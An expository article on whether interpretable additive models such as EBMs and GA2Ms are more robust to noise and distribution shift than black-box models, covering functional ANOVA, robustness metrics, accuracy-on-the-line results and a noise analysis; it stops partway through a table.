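# Are interpretable additive models more robust than black-box models?

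## What are additive models, and why might they be more robust?

An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one for each known fact about a case. Statisticians have worked with such models since the 1980s. Over the past fifteen years, machine-learning researchers have built new versions, chiefly for fields like lending and medicine, where people may need to find out how a model arrives at its predictions. The usual alternatives, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, can combine the facts in almost any way that improves the fit. They are called black-box models because nobody can read off what they have learned. Some statisticians hold that the simpler form of additive models also makes them more robust, meaning that their predictions hold up better when the data are noisy or conditions change, but others doubt it.

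The dispute mostly concerns tabular data, which fits in a spreadsheet with a row for each case and a column for each feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical dataset of a million home mortgage records with more than 50 features, such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the unemployment rate. A model learns from rows with known outcomes, in this case whether the loan was in trouble at a later date, and then predicts the outcome for new rows.

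### The additive form

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the general formula, which for p features reads:

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, β₀ is a constant, and E[y | x] is the expected outcome for a case with those features. The link function, g, is a fixed transformation. It usually leaves a numerical outcome unchanged, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is usually the logarithm of the odds, so the contributions add up on that scale. Each fⱼ is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution. It can be straight, smoothly curved or stepped, and because it depends on only one feature, anyone can plot it. To explain a single prediction, a loan officer can look up the height of each curve at the borrower's values and add the heights.

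The form rules something out, though. The curve for credit score is the same for every borrower. If a low score matters more (on the scale of g) for someone who has borrowed nearly the full value of the house, no choice of curves can express that. Statisticians say in such a case that the two features interact, and Hu and colleagues did find an interaction of this kind, between credit score and loan-to-value ratio, in the mortgage data. An additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, makes room for it:

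g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The second sum covers selected pairs of features. Each pair's function can be plotted as a heat map, so the model stays readable as long as there are few pairs.

### Splitting a function into effects

One could go on adding functions of three features, then four, and so on. Carried to the end, this gives the functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance), which writes any function of p features as

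f(x) = μ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + Σ fⱼₖₗ(xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) + …

with a last component that involves all p features at once. The number of features on which a component jointly depends is its interaction order. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, count 2ᵖ − 1 possible components besides the constant. With ten features that makes 1,023. A GA2M can use at most 55 of them, and a plain additive model uses ten.

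Without further constraints, the decomposition is ambiguous, because part of one component can move into another without changing the total. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Its components could be x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, or they could be −x₁, x₂ and x₁(x₂ + 2), which have the same sum but make x₁ appear to lower the outcome. The usual remedy is to require each component to average to zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of the others. For independent features, this leaves exactly one decomposition, and its components are uncorrelated.

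The components come from averages of f. The constant μ is the average of f. The effect of one feature is the average of f with that feature held fixed, minus μ. The effect of a pair is the average of f with both features held fixed, minus μ and the two single-feature effects.

Take f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ again, and let the two features be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

- The average of f is 0, since x₁, x₂ and their product all average to 0. So μ = 0.
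- With x₁ fixed, the average over x₂ is x₁ + 0 + x₁·0 = x₁. So f₁ = x₁, and by symmetry f₂ = x₂.
- What remains is f₁₂ = x₁x₂.

Because the components are uncorrelated, their variances add. x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, and x₁x₂ has variance 1·1 = 1, so each component accounts for a third of the total variance of 3. The best additive model here is x₁ + x₂, which misses the third that comes from x₁x₂. A GA2M can capture all of the variation.

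These shares depend on both the function and the data. If both features have variance ¼, the interaction's share drops to a ninth. If both have variance 4, it rises to two thirds, even though f is the same. How much an additive model leaves out can therefore depend on where the cases lie. Correlated features complicate this further, because a curve in x₁ alone can then capture part of x₁x₂.

### Fitting the curves

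The first additive models used smoothing splines, which are flexible curves with a penalty on wiggliness. A procedure called backfitting went through the features in turn and refitted each curve to whatever the other curves had left unexplained. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, also goes through the features in turn but builds its curves from decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the credit score is below 640, and gives all cases in the same final group, or leaf, the same value. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

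The EBM algorithm builds a model in two stages, which Hu and colleagues describe in detail. In the first stage, it handles one feature at a time. It fits a shallow tree that may split only on the first feature, adds a small fraction of that tree to the model, and recomputes the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the current predictions. It then does the same for each of the other features in turn, and repeats the whole cycle many times, until further rounds bring no improvement. The shape function for credit score, for example, is the sum of all the trees that split on credit score. Since every tree is piecewise constant, this function looks like a staircase with many small steps.

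The second stage models pairs of features, using the residuals from the first. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, too many to model in full, so a quick filter called FAST ranks them. For each pair, FAST cuts each feature once, dividing the plane into four quadrants, and fits a constant to the residuals in each quadrant. It ranks the pairs by how much their best cuts reduce the error. The algorithm keeps the top pairs (the user sets how many) and cycles through them, fitting small trees that may split only on the pair's two features. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, this crude filter missed some interactions that rose and fell like a sine wave, because four constants approximate such a pattern badly.

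GAMI-Net replaces the trees with small neural networks, one for each feature and each selected pair. It trains the single-feature networks first and drops those that contribute little. It then considers only pairs in which at least one feature was kept, ranks them with FAST, trains networks for the best pairs on the residuals and drops the weak ones. Finally, it retrains all the remaining networks together, which the EBM does not do. A penalty during training discourages the pair functions from duplicating the single-feature curves. The neural additive model (NAM) is simpler. It has one network for each feature and trains them all at the same time by backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. The original version has no pairs, but later extensions add them.

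### What makes a model a black box

EBMs consist of boosted trees and NAMs of neural networks, yet both are interpretable. Models built from these components become opaque through depth and the mixing of features. Each tree in a boosted model is easy to follow, but Yang and colleagues point out that a hundred trees of depth five can have 3,200 leaves in total. A tree's depth, the largest number of questions on the way to a leaf, also limits how many features can act jointly in it. A random forest has the same difficulty, since it averages many trees, usually deep ones that each learn from a different random sample of the data. In an ordinary neural network, the first layer already forms weighted sums of all the features, and later layers recombine those sums, so every feature can interact with every other.

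Each tree of depth one splits on a single feature. Grouping these trees by feature shows that the boosted model is a sum of one-feature functions, and so an additive model. By the same reasoning, boosted trees of depth two have the form of a GA2M. Changing the tree depth, a single software setting, can therefore take a boosted model from fully readable to opaque, which makes boosted trees convenient for studying how the additive restriction affects accuracy.

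Yang and colleagues tried depths one to five. They first simulated 2,000 cases from a formula with a single pairwise interaction. The typical error on new cases (the root mean squared error) was 1.42 at depth one, 0.51 at depth two and 0.69 at depth five. The extra depth increased the error because the formula had no higher-order interactions to model. On hourly records of bicycle rentals, whose true formula is unknown, the error fell from 0.66 at depth one to 0.41 at depth two and 0.40 at depth five. In both tests the error was much higher without interactions (depth one), and almost all of the improvement came from adding pairs (depth two). Neither test involved noisy inputs or a change of conditions.

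### Kinds of noise and kinds of shift

"Noisy" and "changed" each cover several situations, and a model that copes with one may fail in another.

Input noise is error in the recorded features, as when a loan applicant rounds their income up to the nearest ten thousand or a home blood-pressure monitor reads a little high. Label noise is error in the recorded outcomes, as when a clerk marks a repaid loan as a default. Label noise affects a model during training. Input noise can too, but much of the research on it concerns trained models that receive slightly wrong inputs.

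A distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Modeling tabular data, explanation and diagnostics* (Nair and Bhattacharyya, 2023) uses P for the distribution during development and Q for the one in use. Under covariate shift, P(x) and Q(x) differ, but P(y | x) and Q(y | x) are the same. Suppose a bank opens a branch in a university town. Its applicants are now much younger, but a 22-year-old with a given income and debt is as likely to repay as before. Under concept shift, P(y | x) and Q(y | x) differ. For example, after employers allow remote work, an unchanged flat next to the railway station no longer sells at the same premium.

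In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, more of a doctor's patients have influenza in January than in June, but influenza patients have the same symptoms in both months. A patient with a fever is therefore more likely to have influenza in January, and a model trained on summer patients will give probabilities of influenza that are too low in winter.

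People use the word "robust" in different ways. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Validation* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a software package whose robustness test adds noise to the inputs, while a separate test, called resilience, covers data from outside the original distribution. In wider use, robustness includes both, and people also disagree about whether to score how much performance is lost or how much remains.

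### The claim and who makes it

The claim that additive models are more robust owes much to a group of statisticians who worked on model risk at the American bank Wells Fargo, including Agus Sudjianto, Aijun Zhang, Linwei Hu and Vijayan Nair. Regulators expect banks to show that their models are sound. Members of the group have developed additive models, including GAMI-Net, and tests for other people's models, so they have both expertise and a stake in the subject.

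Their reasoning starts from overfitting, the tendency of a flexible model to learn chance patterns in its sample. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans and divides the range of each feature into ten bands. Each band of a single feature then contains about 1,000 loans. A pair of features has 100 combinations of bands, with about 100 loans in each. Five features have 100,000 combinations, most of them empty. An additive model cannot fit patterns at that level of detail, which are partly due to chance and to that extent will not recur in new data.

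Additive models may also be less sensitive to errors in the inputs, but this depends on the input values. For example, an error of size d in x₁ changes the additive prediction x₁ + x₂ by d, whatever the value of x₂, but changes the full function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ by d(1 + x₂). When x₂ = 2, the full function changes by 3d, so the additive prediction is more stable, but it is also wrong by 2x₁ if the interaction is real. When x₂ = −1, the error does not change the full function at all, so the additive model is more sensitive.

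The group's published wording is more cautious than the claim often attached to it. Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023) come closest to that claim in *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization*, where they conclude that "complex models are less robust to perturbation". They trained boosted trees of increasing complexity on Californian house prices. With a low learning rate, the most complex models did no worse than simpler ones on clean test data. When the researchers added random noise to every feature, with a standard deviation 5% of the feature's own, the error rose again for the most complex models. All the models in this comparison were boosted trees, so the result is about complexity and bears only indirectly on additive models.

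The other statements are even less specific. Nair and Bhattacharyya list a model that is "too flexible" among the possible causes of poor robustness. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, write that interpretable features "often lead to more robust models by avoiding overfitting", but that sentence is about a model's inputs and doesn't specify its form. Their earlier paper, *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021), based its case on transparency and the demands of regulators. Yang and colleagues say that shallow trees "sometimes" generalise better. The group clearly asserts that excess flexibility makes a model fragile. To conclude that additive models are more robust, one must also assume that the interactions they leave out are mostly noise. Hu and colleagues make this assumption for their own field, writing that low-order interactions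 capture most of the structure in many areas with tabular data.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-authored, states that "simple-yet-accurate models exist for so many real-world datasets". This claim about accuracy doesn't establish that simple models are more robust, but it makes that easier to believe, since a simple model that is already accurate has less of an accuracy gap to overcome. Rich Caruana, also a computer scientist, helped to create the EBM by co-authoring the 2013 paper that introduced the GA2M and the FAST filter.

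### The opposing view

Sceptics argue that black-box models start with a lead in accuracy, which may well survive a change in the data. Deep neural networks and random forests "typically achieve higher accuracy than simpler interpretable models", according to *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020). If a black-box model's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% when conditions changed, and an additive model's fell from 82% to 80%, the additive model would have lost less, but most users would still want the black-box model. Some general evidence suggests that such leads do tend to survive. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) cites *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which reports a strong correlation between performance on the original distribution and performance outside it.

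The sceptics' case is strongest when the true function contains interactions among three or more features. One simulation by Hu and colleagues used a function with two three-way interactions. With half a million cases and uncorrelated features, unrestricted boosted trees reached a mean squared error of 0.34, while three kinds of GA2M stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. No model could have gone below 0.25, the variance of the noise in the outcome. But the GA2Ms did better on the three functions that had no interactions beyond pairs, with errors of at most 0.26, against 0.31 to 0.35 for the boosted trees.

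Real data often fall between these extremes. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that interpretable models can perform worse, but describe EBMs as comparable to the best boosting methods. On the mortgage records, boosted trees ranked a randomly chosen troubled loan above a randomly chosen sound one 86.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% for an EBM. A black-box model could easily lose a lead that small if its performance then dropped faster than the EBM's.

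## What does it mean for a prediction to be robust?

Whether additive models are more robust than black-box models depends partly on how one measures robustness. Researchers use the term for how far a model's predictions move when the data change, how much performance the model loses (its degradation), and how well it performs afterwards. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

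### Measures that can disagree

Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant the same 20% chance of default. Errors in the inputs cannot change its predictions or worsen its ranking of applicants by risk, because it ranks them all equally. The model is useless, yet some definitions would count it as robust. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), for example, requires only that performance be consistent between training and testing, and adds that "the performance itself is irrelevant".

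Even a model that always makes the same prediction can lose accuracy when outcomes change. If 80% of applicants repay, a lender who expects everyone to repay is right 80% of the time. If only 70% repay during a recession, the lender's accuracy falls to 70%, although the predictions haven't changed. Predictions can also change while accuracy stays the same. If noise turns five of every hundred predictions from correct to wrong and another five from wrong to correct, one applicant in ten gets a different decision.

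Sceptics point out that degradation and final performance can also rank models differently. An additive model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.78 loses less than a black-box model that falls from 0.86 to 0.81, but it ends up less accurate.

A small drop in accuracy may just mean that a model's accuracy was already low. *TabularMath* (2026) tested nine methods on tables made from school mathematics problems and counted how many answers were exactly right. When the answers lay beyond the range seen in training, the accuracy of TabPFN v2.5, a large pretrained neural network, dropped by 31.7 percentage points to 7.8%. The accuracy of the tree ensembles dropped very little, but it started near zero and ended at 0.2% or below.

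### How far predictions move

Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, define a measure of movement called average root perturbed prediction volatility, or ArPPV. They too worked on model risk at Wells Fargo. Their procedure takes each case i, with prediction ŷᵢ, and adds small random noise to its features K times. The model then makes a new prediction ŷᵢₖ for each noisy copy. The volatility for one case is the typical size of the change, and ArPPV averages it over all n cases:

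rPPVᵢ = √[ (1/K) Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² ]

ArPPV = (1/n) Σᵢ rPPVᵢ

If a model predicts a 30% risk of default for a borrower, and 32%, 28%, 31% and 29% for four noisy copies of the borrower's data, the rPPV is about 1.6 percentage points. Prakash R and colleagues left the borrower's actual outcome out of the formula because comparing noisy predictions with it would mix instability with errors the model makes even without noise.

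The perturbation budget, b, sets the size of the noise as a fraction of each feature's standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of 30,000 dollars, a budget of 2% means noise with a standard deviation of 600 dollars, so nearly all the errors are smaller than 1,800 dollars. Prakash R and colleagues recommend small budgets, because a good model ought to respond when an important feature changes a lot. A model whose predictions barely change under heavy noise may be too insensitive to its inputs to be useful.

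A small budget does not remove this problem entirely. For a prediction c·x, where x has standard deviation σ, the rPPV is about |c|·b·σ. Halving the slope c therefore halves the ArPPV at any budget, even if the original slope was correct. To tell a steep but correct response from an unstable one, the researchers vary one feature at a time and check whether the prediction keeps moving in one direction. If the curve rises and falls within a tiny range, the model has probably fitted noise. The researchers would use ArPPV to call one model less robust than another only if both perform similarly and capture the expected relationships.

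The noise can be independent across features or can follow the correlations in the data. Suppose the noise in each of x₁ and x₂ has standard deviation s, with correlation r between them. The prediction x₁ + x₂ then typically changes by s√(2(1 + r)), which is 1.41s for independent noise and 1.95s when r = 0.9. The prediction x₁ − x₂ typically changes by s√(2(1 − r)), which falls from 1.41s to 0.45s. Correlated noise therefore changes predictions more when a model adds two similar features and less when it uses the difference between them. Prakash R and colleagues generally prefer correlated noise because it avoids implausible combinations of values. But real errors need not follow the correlations in the data. For example, a clerk who mistypes one month's bill will not usually make a matching mistake in the next.

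Another choice is whether to add the same amount of noise to every case. An error of $600 is small for someone who earns $400,000, but in a crowded part of the income range it can move a person past many others. The adaptive version of the method divides each feature into bins with equal numbers of cases, measures the spread in each bin, and adds less noise where the cases lie close together. The test therefore penalizes a model less for a jagged curve in the crowded region, where most of its predictions will fall.

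### The tests in PiML

Sudjianto and colleagues define the robustness and resilience tests in their PiML package as measures of how much a model's performance degrades. According to the *Robustness* page of the PiML user guide, in the robustness test the software adds noise to the features of the test cases, runs the model again, and scores the new predictions against the original outcomes. It repeats this ten times at each noise level. Users can restrict the test to the cases with the largest errors, for example the worst 30%.

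Scoring against the original outcomes makes sense for recording errors, because an applicant who rounds up their income is no more likely to repay. If their income really rises, however, the chance of repayment may rise too, and the test would penalise a model for correctly adjusting its prediction.

By default, PiML adds independent, normally distributed noise to each numerical feature. It also offers quantile noise, which moves a case up or down in the ranking of a feature's values and replaces its value with the one at the new rank. This suits skewed features, but a small shift in rank can change the value a lot. In the guide's example, the values are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50, and a shift of about a tenth of the ranking turns a 3 into a 40.

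The resilience test asks how a model would cope with a different mix of cases. Since PiML has no data from the future, it picks out part of the existing test set and measures performance there. PiML's *Resilience* page describes four ways to choose that part:

- The worst-sample scenario takes the cases on which the model being tested makes its largest errors.
- The hard-sample scenario trains a boosted-tree model, finds the cases it predicts worst, and trains another boosted-tree model to recognise such cases. Every model then faces the same hard cases.
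- The outer-sample scenario takes the cases farthest from the average of the training data.
- The worst-cluster scenario groups similar cases together and takes the group on which the model performs worst.

In the worst-sample and worst-cluster scenarios, an additive model and a black-box model may be tested on quite different cases, so their scores are hard to compare. The worst sample is also flawed because PiML selects it by looking at the outcomes. It will include borrowers who seemed safe but defaulted after losing their jobs. No model could have predicted those defaults from the recorded features, so poor performance on this sample is partly bad luck. The hard-sample scenario is fairer because every model is tested on the same cases, but it may favor models whose mistakes differ from those of boosted trees.

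To show how the selected cases differ from the rest, PiML can compute the population stability index (PSI) for each feature. It divides the feature's range into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − base share) · ln(new share / base share)

Prakash R and colleagues use the same index to find where a model is volatile. In their credit-card data, one repayment feature had the value 0 for 51% of ordinary cases and 88% of the most volatile ones. That bin adds (0.88 − 0.51) · ln(0.88 / 0.51) ≈ 0.20 to the PSI. PiML's guide calls a total of about 0.55 a significant change. The PSI is infinite if a bin is empty in one group but not in the other, which happened with this feature because 0.02% of the ordinary cases had a value that none of the most volatile ones had. The PSI is also computed for one feature at a time, without using the outcome, so it stays at zero if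 the only change is that features become more correlated or that their relation to the outcome shifts.

### Simulated and real shifts

Such tests rearrange or distort data the developer already has. They can imitate covariate shift but cannot show how people's behaviour will differ in another state or after a change in the law. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined real differences between places and years in American census data and traffic records. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of original and new populations. They used a statistical method to split each drop in accuracy into parts due to covariate shift and concept shift. Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of the pairs.

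The researchers suspect missing features are the reason. A person's income depends on the local economy as well as their age and education, but the census table has no column for the local economy. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version of the study, again found concept shifts to be the most common.

Another large study, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), found a different pattern in a collection of 15 prediction tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes in a racial group absent from the training data. Accuracy fell most where the frequency of the outcome had changed most (a correlation of 0.71), and the losses had no clear relation to concept shift. The two studies chose different datasets and measured shift differently, so neither establishes what a typical shift looks like. But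 testing a model with random noise does not show how it would handle either of the problems they describe.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

Shifts vary, but their effects on different models can be surprisingly regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on data like their training data and on shifted data. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the unshifted data, with both axes on a probit scale, which spreads out values near 0 and 1. On many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models that sorted small photographs into ten categories, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set of photographs. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%.

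The models lost a predictable amount of accuracy. Changing a model's settings, training time or training set size moved it along the line and rarely off it. Logistic regression lay on the same line as deep neural networks. Logistic regression is an additive model whose shape functions are all linear, so the additive form made it no more robust in these tests than its accuracy predicted.

Miller and colleagues derive such a line mathematically for a simple case. Two equally common classes have centres at μ and −μ, and the features scatter normally around them with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and also push the centres in a random direction.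 With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the push has little effect on accuracy. This leaves

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model that starts at 0.86 ends at about 0.775, one that starts at 0.80 ends at 0.722, and one that starts at 0.60 ends at 0.570. The weakest model loses 3 points and the strongest 8.5, although all of them lie on the same line. Low degradation can therefore be a by-product of low accuracy.

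The approximation improves with the square root of the number of features, so the guarantee is ten times looser for a table with 50 features than for an image with 5,000 pixel values. Mania and Sra (2020) offer another explanation in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, based on how similar models are in which cases they get right and wrong. If so, additive models might depart from the linear trend where their mistakes differ most from those of other models.

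On tabular data, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after the shift, across all 15 tasks and 19 types of model. Part of this correlation must arise because some tasks are easier than others. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models (neural networks pretrained on large numbers of tables) on three of the same tasks. Again, the models that did better on the original distribution tended to do better after the shift, but their performance did not drop any less.

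### The line as a baseline

The line gives a fairer standard for judging robustness. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as

effective robustness = accuracy after − β(accuracy before)

where β is the accuracy after the shift that ordinary models with the same original accuracy reach. A model is unusually robust only if it beats that expectation.

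Suppose the line just calculated, with α/γ = 0.7, applies to the invented pair of models from earlier. The additive model should have fallen from 0.80 to 0.722 but reached 0.78, 5.8 points above the line. The black-box model should have fallen to 0.775 but reached 0.81, 3.5 points above the line. The additive model is therefore more robust for its level of accuracy, though it is still less accurate. With a flatter line, the black-box model could be the more robust one. Taori and colleagues caution that high effective robustness does not make a method useful by itself, so they also report how much the method changes accuracy on the shifted data. This matters because, in tests by Gardner and colleagues, training methods designed for robustness reduced the drop in accuracy mainly by lowering the original accuracy.

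### Where the line breaks down

The line can fail under random noise, the standard test of robustness in PiML. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the small photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. With noise that had the same correlations as the images, it explained 93%. The line failed altogether on tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models that had detected tumours with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

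Concept shift also weakens the line. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, and fitted a line for each change of population. In the five cases where concept shift caused most of the loss, the line explained between 4% and 51% of the variation. It explained 75% for a shift from 2010 to 2017 that mostly affected the inputs, and 84% when they simulated a covariate shift by changing the mix of ages. Original accuracy is therefore a poor guide to later accuracy under concept shift, which was the most common kind of shift in their data.

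Sometimes models with higher accuracy before the shift have lower accuracy after it. Sanyal and colleagues produced this effect on satellite images by adding label noise (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024). It disappeared when they stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels exactly. This fits the argument that overfitting makes flexible models fragile, but it also suggests that a better stopping rule may be enough to fix the problem in a black-box model.

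*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) found a similar pattern in real tables with up to about ten million training rows. With small training sets, performance before and after the shift mostly improved together. From around a million rows, some neural networks kept improving on the original distribution while getting worse on the shifted data. This was clearest in predictions of weather, flight delays and cooking times, and when the researchers used data from the original distribution to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. When they instead used data resembling the shifted conditions, performance after the shift generally held steady or improved. The problem was milder in boosted trees.

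A good overall correlation can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of standard shifted datasets for groups of cases in which models with higher original accuracy tended to have lower accuracy after the shift. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted data. Because the search was designed to find such groups, their size does not show how often a user would encounter them by chance. But a hospital or bank whose cases resemble one of these groups could get less accurate predictions by choosing the model with the higher original accuracy.

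## Does noise in the inputs hurt additive models less?

An interaction makes a prediction depend on several features together, so an error in any one of them can distort the prediction. This is the main theoretical reason to expect noisy inputs to hurt additive models less. The argument works well for how much noise changes predictions, but it is much weaker for accuracy, because a model that leaves out a real interaction will be wrong in some cases even when its inputs are perfect.

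### Why interactions amplify noise

The relevant mathematics is the analysis of Boolean functions, which O'Donnell's textbook (2021) introduces with an election. Every voter picks one of two candidates at random. The voting machine keeps each vote with probability r and otherwise replaces it with a coin toss. The chance that the winner stays the same depends on the voting rule. If one voter decides the election, the chance is 95% at r = 0.9. If votes are coded as +1 and −1 and their product decides the winner, changing any single vote flips the result. With 25 voters and the same r, the chance under this rule is only 54%.

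The same reasoning applies to tabular data. Suppose the features are independent, and each recorded value is correct with probability r and otherwise a random draw from the feature's usual distribution, as if a clerk had copied it from another applicant's form. O'Donnell handles this general case with the functional ANOVA decomposition. For one component f of order k and variance v, we can compare the value f(x) at the correct features with the value f(x̃) at the recorded ones.

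- With probability rᵏ, all k recorded values are correct. The component then keeps its value, and the product f(x)·f(x̃) averages v.
- Otherwise, at least one of the k values is a random draw. The component averages to zero over any one of its features, so the product averages to zero.
- Overall, the product therefore averages rᵏv.
- The squared change is f(x)² + f(x̃)² − 2f(x)f(x̃). Each of the two squares averages v, which leaves

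average squared change = 2(1 − rᵏ)v

At r = 0.9, the change is 0.20v for a component of order 1, 0.38v for order 2 and 0.82v for order 5. When errors are rare, the change is almost proportional to the order. At r = 0.99, for example, a component of order 5 changes 4.9 times as much as one of order 1. When nearly every value is wrong, every component changes by about 2v, whatever its order.

The changes in different components are uncorrelated, so they add up. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the total change at r = 0.9 is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.38 = 0.78. The interaction accounts for a third of the function's variance but almost half of this change. The predictions of an additive model that predicts x₁ + x₂ change by only 0.40. Under this kind of noise, the predictions of every additive model change by exactly 2(1 − r)V, where V is their variance,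 whatever the shape of the model's curves, and no model whose predictions have the same variance can change by less.

This advantage applies to the additive score and partly disappears once someone turns the score into a decision. For example, a majority vote adds up the votes, which is purely additive, and then checks whether the total is positive. The check creates interactions, because one person's vote matters only if the others are nearly tied. In a large electorate, only about 64% of the variance of the outcome comes from components of order 1. At r = 0.9, errors change the winner in about 14% of elections, compared with 5% when one voter decides. A lender that uses an additive model creates the same kind of interactions when it approves everyone above a cut-off score.

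### What it costs to leave an interaction out

To see how noise affects accuracy, suppose that the outcome depends on the component through the correct features, but the model receives only the recorded ones. If the model includes the component, noise adds 2(1 − rᵏ)v to its average squared error. Leaving the component out adds v, with or without noise, so it is better only when rᵏ is below one half.

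| Order of the component | Error from keeping it at r = 0.9 | Leaving it out is better if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20v | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38v | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.54v | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.82v | 0.87 |
| 7 | 1.04v | 0.91 |

When 10% of the values in a table are replaced at random, which is already a high error rate, an additive model gains from omitting an interaction only if the interaction involves seven or more features. Omitting an interaction between two features helps only once almost 30% of the values are random.

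Even then, shrinking a real component is better than dropping it. Multiplying the component by a number c changes the error to v(1 + c² − 2crᵏ), which is smallest at c = rᵏ, where it equals v(1 − r²ᵏ). This is below v, the error from dropping the component, whenever r is above zero. For a pair at r = 0.9, shrinking the interaction to 81% of its size gives an error of 0.34v, compared with 0.38v at full size and v if it is dropped.

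Flexible models can learn such shrinkage from data that contain the same noise. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) proves a closely related result about dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero while a neural network trains. When dropout is applied to the inputs at rate p, an interaction among k features appears in the training data at roughly (1 − p)ᵏ times its true strength. This factor is exact when the interaction is a product of functions that each equal zero at zero. A dropout rate of 20% leaves 80% of a single-feature effect but only 41% of an interaction among four features.

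Shrinkage helps less when the interactions are real. Lengerich and colleagues added k columns of random numbers to a set of newsgroup posts that a network had to sort into 20 categories. They also added a 21st category, which applied whenever all k numbers exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one added column to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On New York bike-share records, where demand depends on combinations of hour, day and week, the best rate was zero.

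Now suppose the interaction is spurious, a chance pattern the model picked up during training. It then adds v to the error on new cases, whether the inputs are clean or noisy. Noise doesn't change the amount because the recorded values have the same distribution as the clean ones and the component is still unrelated to the outcome.

| Component | Extra error, clean inputs | Extra error, noisy inputs |
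|---|---|---|
| Real, kept | 0 | 2(1 − rᵏ)v |
| Real, left out | v | v |
| Spurious, kept | v | v |
| Spurious, left out | 0 | 0 |

An additive model is thus more accurate because it leaves out spurious interactions, but its advantage is the same with and without noise. It therefore loses as much accuracy to noise as a model that includes them, so measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy would show no benefit. Its predictions do change less when noise is added.

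This result depends on the noise leaving the distribution of inputs unchanged. If the features are correlated, independent errors produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a tiny flat with six bedrooms. A spurious interaction can take extreme values there, and noise then increases the error it causes. This might partly explain why the most complex boosted trees in the Californian house-price test by Cui and colleagues did well on clean data and badly on noisy data. But those models may also have learned real, fine detail that the noise wiped out, which would produce the same pattern.

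### Small errors and jagged curves

Replacing a value with a random one is a large error, but rounding and measurement errors are usually small. When errors are small, the shape of a component can matter more than its order. The following table compares five functions with variance 1. The features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and each has a random error with standard deviation 0.05.

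| Function | Features used | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Product of two features | 2 | 0.0050 |
| Product of five features | 5 | 0.013 |
| Single step from −1 to 1 at the average | 1 | 0.064 |
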